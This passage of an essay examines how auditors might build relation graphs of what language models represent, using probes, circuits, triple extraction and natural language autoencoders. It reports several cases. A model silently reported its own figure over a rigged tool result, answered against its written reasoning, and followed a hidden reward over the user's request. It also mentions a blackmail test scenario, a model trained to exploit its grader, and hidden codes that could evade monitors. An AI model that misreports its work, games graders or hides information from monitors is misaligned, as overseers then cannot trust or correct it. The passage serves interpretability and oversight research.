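In practice, on the task with two pairs of objects, an algorithm that begins by copying one of the objects passed only about half of the tests, whichever kind of map was used. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

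The result resembles an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system runs almost any program if you may pair up their states however you like. The usual reply was that running a program requires the right causes and effects as well as the right sequence of states. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal abstraction already includes this requirement, so the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument.

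### Structure without labels

The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point about structure in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our experience. Newman explained structure with a map of acquaintances. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people. He objected that you can find relations with any given structure in any collection that has the right number of members. So if you know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, you know only how many things there are.

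Suppose an auditor reports that a network contains two things related like this:

model —1— deceives —2— user

For any two units in a network, say 12 and 40, we can define a relation that holds from 12 to 40 and nowhere else. The network then "contains" the graph of that relation, but in this sense so does any object with at least two parts.

Newman himself concluded that a statement about structure is informative if it concerns a definite relation. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) uses this reply to defend a comparison between language models and brain scans. In both, the relation is fixed in advance and holds between words whose representations are most similar. A match is therefore a discovery, because the two might not have matched. The polar probe described earlier also meets Newman's condition, because its directions for "follows"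 and "helps" stay fixed while researchers test it on new texts.

Even when a relation is definite, an auditor still has to name it. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes a reading of the objection on which structural knowledge is far from trivial but does not settle which objects have the structure. Labels raise a similar problem, because the graphs of "M1 deceives Ana" and "M1 advises Ana" have the same shape. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence from outside the graph, such as the texts that produce the activations and the behaviour that follows.

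### Rival logs of the same thoughts

Even that evidence may leave more than one graph to choose from. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises this objection to Chalmers's proposal to log an AI system's beliefs and goals. It draws on W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters assign beliefs and desires together, by finding the combination that makes the most sense of what someone does. Several incompatible combinations may do this equally well. If so, a thought log partly reflects the interpreter's earlier choices, and there may be no unique list of thoughts to recover.

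Suppose M1 doesn't warn Ana about a fault. One log might record that M1 wants to help her and believes she already knows. Another might record that it wants to mislead her and believes she doesn't. Both logs fit this behaviour, but only the second is alarming.

For this pair, an auditor can intervene as well as observe. If a probe finds where M1 encodes what Ana knows, the auditor can change the encoding to "Ana doesn't know" and see whether M1 now warns her. The deeper worry is that someone could redraw both logs to fit the new result. The abstract gives no example of two logs that survive such tests on a real system, so for now this is a risk, not a known failure. The abstract also allows that Chalmers could avoid the problem by justifying stricter constraints on interpretation.

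### What it would take for a graph to be true of a network

The definition in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) shows exactly where the auditor's choice enters. It specifies when a network correctly encodes a knowledge base, a set of logical statements that could equally be written as a graph.

Start with a reading *i*, which assigns to each state of the network a set of worlds, the ones that fit what the state represents. Run the network until it settles, either into one state or into a cycle. Then combine the worlds for the states it settles into, and call the result *W*. For a knowledge base *K*:

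- The network is a *neural model* of *K* if *W* isn't empty and *K* is true in every world in *W*.
- It is a *semantic encoding* of *K* if, in addition, the statements true throughout *W* are exactly those that follow from *K*.

One of their examples has two neurons, *A* and *B*. *A* switches on if 2 − *A* − 1.5*B* ≥ 0, and *B* switches on if 2 − *B* − 1.5*A* ≥ 0. Wherever you start, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If 1 means true, *W* contains the worlds where *A* and *B* are both true or both false, so the network is a semantic encoding of "*A* if and only if *B*".

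Now let 1 mean true for *A* but false for *B*. The same network, with the same weights, then encodes exclusive-or. The simplest kind of reading that Odense and d'Avila Garcez define doesn't allow this, because it requires every neuron to use the same code for "true". That rule is sensible for a network someone builds by hand, but a trained network need not satisfy it.

Without limits on *i*, the definition is too easy to satisfy. A network that always settles into one state would meet it for any knowledge base, because *i* could map that state to the worlds that make the knowledge base true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore require *i* to come from an agreed set of readings, but they don't specify the set because it depends on the network and the logic.

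You can apply the definition to a single conversation by treating the model's activations as the state. Suppose that, on an agreed reading, they represent both that M1 advises Ana and that M1 deceives her. A graph with only the advice is true of the network, because the network is a neural model of it. But the network isn't a semantic encoding of that graph, because the graph would have to cover everything the activations represent, including the deception. If the activations represent a contradiction, no world fits them, so *W* is empty and no graph counts as true of the network.

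The definition doesn't involve interventions, so a graph can meet it even if the network never uses the states in question. To be faithful as well, the graph has to pass the causal tests on the same reading.

### Narrowing the choice

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which removes the worst cases. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the non-linear map succeeded at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map's success roughly followed the model's improvement at the task, as you would expect if the map were measuring something in the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

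Restricting the maps to linear ones also leaves more than one reading possible, since both readings of the exclusive-or network are linear. The restriction could hide non-linear codes, which researchers have found in small recurrent networks. In 2025, though, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear code.

Auditors can also **use control tasks**, which test whether the decoder would succeed even if the network did not represent what is being decoded. The simplest control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. The non-linear map fails this control because it succeeds on the random network too. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) developed a stricter control, using a language model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data showed the grid before and after each program,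 but not the grid states in between. Jin and Rinard trained a probe to decode those intermediate states, then trained it to decode the states that would result if the same commands had different effects.

The comparison is fair only if the alternative rules are at least as easy to decode as the real ones, apart from anything the model has learned. If the probe still does better on the real rules, some of its accuracy comes from what the model has learned. The probe did do better, which is good evidence that the model had computed the hidden steps. Alternatives are harder to invent for ordinary language. It is easy to change what "turn right" does to a robot, but hard to say what text would look like if "deceives" meant something else.

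A third test is to **require success on new cases**. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed, presumably because it had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this kind of test. They think the theorem shows that a network can implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, but that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do next. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, the child should still cope when you replace the faces with arrows.

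This is the most useful of the tests for an auditor, who wants to know about conversations that haven't happened yet. It can't distinguish the two readings of exclusive-or, because both are right on all four possible inputs.

Finally, the auditor could **prefer the smallest adequate graph**. Networks that generalise well often seem to have found compact solutions, which is a reason to expect this to work. But for exclusive-or, the one-step graph is smaller than the two-step graph, and a graph that goes straight from the inputs to the answer is smaller still, though it describes nothing inside the network. To rule that graph out, the auditor has to specify the internal edits whose effects a graph must predict, and that decision then does much to determine which graph is chosen. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they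 ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a rival explanation.

### Measuring how much auditors would disagree

If no rule picks one graph, it helps to know how much the result depends on the auditor. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures this for circuits in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of task as the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Mahale used only settings from published software, ran 15,840 combinations of them, and turned each circuit into the kind of standard statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

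Fewer than half of the combinations produced a statement. Among those that did, two chosen at random produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to late layers.

Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers mattered, the disagreement fell to 27%. That is lower than for random circuits, but still bad for an audit.

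*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that look different but do the same thing, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale checked whether his circuits were interchangeable and found that they weren't. They got similar numbers of examples right, but agreed on which ones barely more often than chance. His study covers one small model and one task. It also examines circuits, which are wiring diagrams, so relation graphs could be more or less stable.

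Mahale suggests accepting a statement only if a large enough share of defensible settings lead to it. Even his most lenient threshold was 80%, about twice the share that led to the most common statement. An auditor could treat relation graphs the same way and certify only what follows from all the graphs that pass the tests. When both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 1, both readings imply that the inputs are equal. The auditor could certify that the hidden layer represents the inputs as equal, but not that it represents both as 1.

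## Building the graph from text instead of from activations

Auditors who decode activations can get different graphs from the same network. They have less to disagree about if they start from text, because anyone can see which words a model produced. On the external view, one program would turn those words into a graph and another would draw conclusions from it. The text could be the model's answers, its written reasoning or a machine translation of its activations.

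*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the choice of text matters. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

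A graph of the transcript would contain both numbers, and a constraint that reported results must match tool results would catch the mismatch but not explain it. Translations of the model's activations suggested that it had computed 491 in advance and relied on its own figure. An attribution graph supported this explanation.

| Source of the text | What the graph describes | What it leaves open |
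|---|---|---|
| answers | what the model told people | whether the model represented something else |
| written reasoning | the steps the model wrote down | whether those steps produced the answer |
| translated activations | what the translator wrote about selected activations | whether the translation is right, and what the other activations encode |

### What the model told people

A graph of answers has to record who made each claim. Suppose M1 tells Ana that her brakes are safe. If the auditor writes "the brakes are safe" directly onto the sheet, they have accepted M1's claim as true. In Sowa's notation, the claim belongs in a nested box, as the theme of a `[Tell]` whose agent is M1. If an inspector has found the brakes faulty, a computer can then infer that M1 told Ana something false. To call this deception, the auditor would also need evidence that M1 represented the brakes as faulty,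 which its answer to Ana doesn't provide.

Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, measured how much a program loses when it reads a graph instead of the original text. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The pipeline has four steps:

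1. A language model splits each sentence into simple statements and replaces pronouns with what they refer to.
2. A second model turns each statement into triples, using 28 relations from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts.
3. A search program adds up to 80 ConceptNet facts that might connect the two sentences.
4. A third, smaller model reads only the triples and gives a verdict.

In one example, the first sentence is about two young girls playing soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the second is "The children are outdoors." The small model receives twelve triples, including `girl CapableOf play` and `play AtLocation park`, and predicts that the first sentence implies the second. An auditor can compare each triple with the sentences, correct any that are wrong, and rerun the last step.

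For comparison, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same small model on the original sentences. SNLI consists of image captions, while the three rounds of ANLI use longer passages and sentences that people wrote to fool strong models. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Test | Triples only | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.2% | 57.2% |
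| ANLI, round 3 | 46.3% | 55.3% |

The SNLI result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can score well without comparing the two sentences in each pair much. Earlier researchers found that a simple classifier could score 67% by reading only the second sentence. The ANLI gap is more relevant to an auditor, whose texts will rarely be as simple as captions. Adding about 600,000 training pairs raised the ANLI scores by only 0.6 points on average, so Boufouss and colleagues blame the triples rather than a shortage of data.

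The triples lose some distinctions. They represent "since 1953" and "in 1953" the same way and have no relation for "taller than" or "at least three". They also can't properly represent "X believes that Y" or "X may Y", because no relation can enclose a whole statement, so an auditor couldn't distinguish "the model may deceive the user" from "the model deceives the user". A richer notation could fix these problems, but not mistakes made earlier in the pipeline. The model that splits sentences fell into repetitive loops on 7% of ANLI sentences, and the clean-up may also have removed real facts. Boufouss and colleagues didn't score the triples directly, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the notation and how much from extraction errors.

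### A verdict is not yet a proof

The last step is a language model, which may add knowledge of its own, so Boufouss and colleagues' claim that the list of triples contains all the information used for a verdict is too strong. In the soccer example, the ConceptNet facts include that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors, but the triples place only the playing in the park, not the girls. Proving that the children are outdoors would require two more rules: whoever performs an action is where the action happens, and whatever is in an outdoor place is outdoors. The model reached the right verdict without being given either rule.

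Removing the ConceptNet facts made almost no difference on SNLI. A model trained without them scored 89.5%, and one trained the same way with them scored 89.2%. Boufouss and colleagues conclude that SNLI is simple enough not to need outside facts. The model may also have learned from ordinary text that girls are children. If so, an auditor who approves every triple hasn't checked everything the verdict depends on.

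ProoFVer, a 2022 fact-checking system that Boufouss and colleagues discuss, comes closer to producing a proof. It generates a series of small changes that link a claim to the evidence, labels each with a logical operator and derives the verdict from the operators alone. Anyone can therefore recompute the verdict from the labels, although the labels themselves can be wrong.

Replacing the small model with projection or Peirce's rules would go further, since the verdict would then follow from the graph. It would also expose gaps that a language model can cover up. For example, "the model deceives the user" becomes two triples:

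`model CapableOf deceive`

`user ReceivesAction deceive`

Despite its name, `CapableOf` here means that the subject performs the action. Under the extraction rules, the denial should be `model NotCapableOf deceive_user`, with the verb and its object joined into one label. A program that compares labels exactly would miss the contradiction unless someone added a rule connecting `deceive` to `deceive_user`.

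### What the model wrote on the way

An auditor can use a graph of a model's written reasoning to check whether each step follows from earlier ones and whether the answer agrees with the steps. Opus 4.6 sometimes gave answers that disagreed with its steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which its written calculations kept giving 24, but it kept answering 48.

The graph will still lack any influence that the model didn't write down. In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. A graph of the conversation would show that the model had disobeyed the user, but the auditor would have to guess that the reward was the reason. The effect of the reward was fragile and apparently didn't occur in the public version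 of the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. A graph built from a model's written reasoning therefore covers less of what the model does.

### Translating activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes a model's activations as text, whereas a sparse autoencoder encodes them as features. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and generates a description of it, usually about 500 tokens long. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation.

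At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in that form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would need to keep in mind to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations at the ends of the passages, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Then they used reinforcement learning to favour descriptions from which the reconstructor could recreate the activation more accurately, and trained the reconstructor alongside. If *h* is the real activation, *ĥ* the recreated one and *h̄* the average activation, the measure of success is

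fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means it recreates every activation perfectly. The first stage of training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't guarantee that people can trust the descriptions. The two parts might, for instance, use a private code that hides information in the choice or order of words. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

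The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the descriptions contain. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description included a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

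The most convincing evidence comes from a fault that the researchers didn't yet understand. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to messages written in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Nobody had asked the NLA about languages, so its descriptions weren't repeating a suggestion.

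### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has read, which the researchers call confabulations, and further training didn't make them less common. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

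This is a poor fit for relation graphs, which need details such as who deceives whom, not just the theme of deception. The workspace readout has a similar weakness, since it returns concepts without their roles. In the test with the rigged tool, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A program that turns descriptions into graphs could easily draw a `[Plan]` box there.

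The descriptions can also contradict themselves. Before the rhyme, when the model could still have finished the poem in several ways, the description offered various endings. An auditor who put them all on one sheet as facts could use Peirce's rules to derive anything from them. But when the researchers had descriptions rewritten to make them coherent, the fraction of variance explained fell substantially, so the rewriting had removed information about the activation. It would be better to record each ending in its own box, as something the model was considering.

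Coverage is also limited, partly because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. The researchers find it impractical to translate all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and they usually sampled 50 tokens per response when looking for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, they found the suspicion in the sampled descriptions less often than the model stated it in writing. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement didn't mention it. Coverage also depends on the layer. In an audit of a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, descriptions from just before the middle of the network referred to the grading system. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual biases but didn't connect them to the grader.

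In that audit, AI agents that could use the NLA and talk to the model sometimes identified the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The agents succeeded by recognising a theme, that the model had information about flaws in its grader, rather than by decoding a relation between two parties.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that this translation is proving feasible, although a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve. His team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

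### Following one sentence to a verdict

You could combine an NLA with the triple extractor and replace the small model with projection. Suppose the activation encodes that the model is deceiving the user.

| Step | Correct result | Could the roles be swapped unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| describe the activation | "The model is answering the user, who is being deceived by it." | Yes. The opposite claim would read just as well. |
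| split into simple statements | "The user is being deceived by the model." | Yes, if the program takes "who" to mean the model. |
| extract triples | `model CapableOf deceive`, `user ReceivesAction deceive` | Yes. The victim comes first in a passive sentence, and the format allows either order. |
| pool the triples | the same two, among others | Yes, if the text describes another deception. |
| convert to a conceptual graph | `[Model]←(Agnt)←[Deceive]→(Ptnt)→[User]` | Only until someone tests it, since a reversed conversion rule would get every sentence wrong. |
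| ask whether any system misleads a person | yes | No. Projection keeps agents and patients apart. |

Pooling can lose the information about who did what to whom, even if every triple is correct. Suppose the text says that the model deceives the user and that a broker deceives a supplier. The four pooled triples list the model and the broker as deceivers and the user and the supplier as deceived, but they would be the same if the model deceived the supplier and the broker deceived the user. As in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally, each event needs its own box, so the extractor should number the events before pooling the triples. Testing on SNLI wouldn't reveal the problem, because its captions typically describe a single event.

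A swap in the first step may barely affect the NLA's score. Suppose the roles account for 1% of the variance, and swapping them reverses the sign of that part of the activation. The recreated activation is then off by twice that part, which adds 4% of the variance to the squared error. A score of 0.70 would drop to about 0.66, which wouldn't look suspicious to an auditor who didn't know the right answer. An auditor would learn more by writing the description both ways, running both through the reconstructor and checking which result is closer to the real activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were noisy, so the auditor would need to repeat the comparison at many tokens.

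The later steps are easier to test, because the auditor can write sentences with known roles, swap the roles and check that the graph swaps them too. Boufouss and colleagues found that their first set of instructions led the extractor to confuse agents with patients, and they corrected this after a panel of language-model judges reviewed 36 items. A sample that small can miss rare errors. If an extractor swaps roles in 1% of sentences, a random sample of 36 will contain no swaps about 70% of the time. If the auditor tested 300 sentences and found no swaps, they could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only for sentences of the kind tested. NLA descriptions would need their own test, because they are often fragmentary and their writing gets worse during training.
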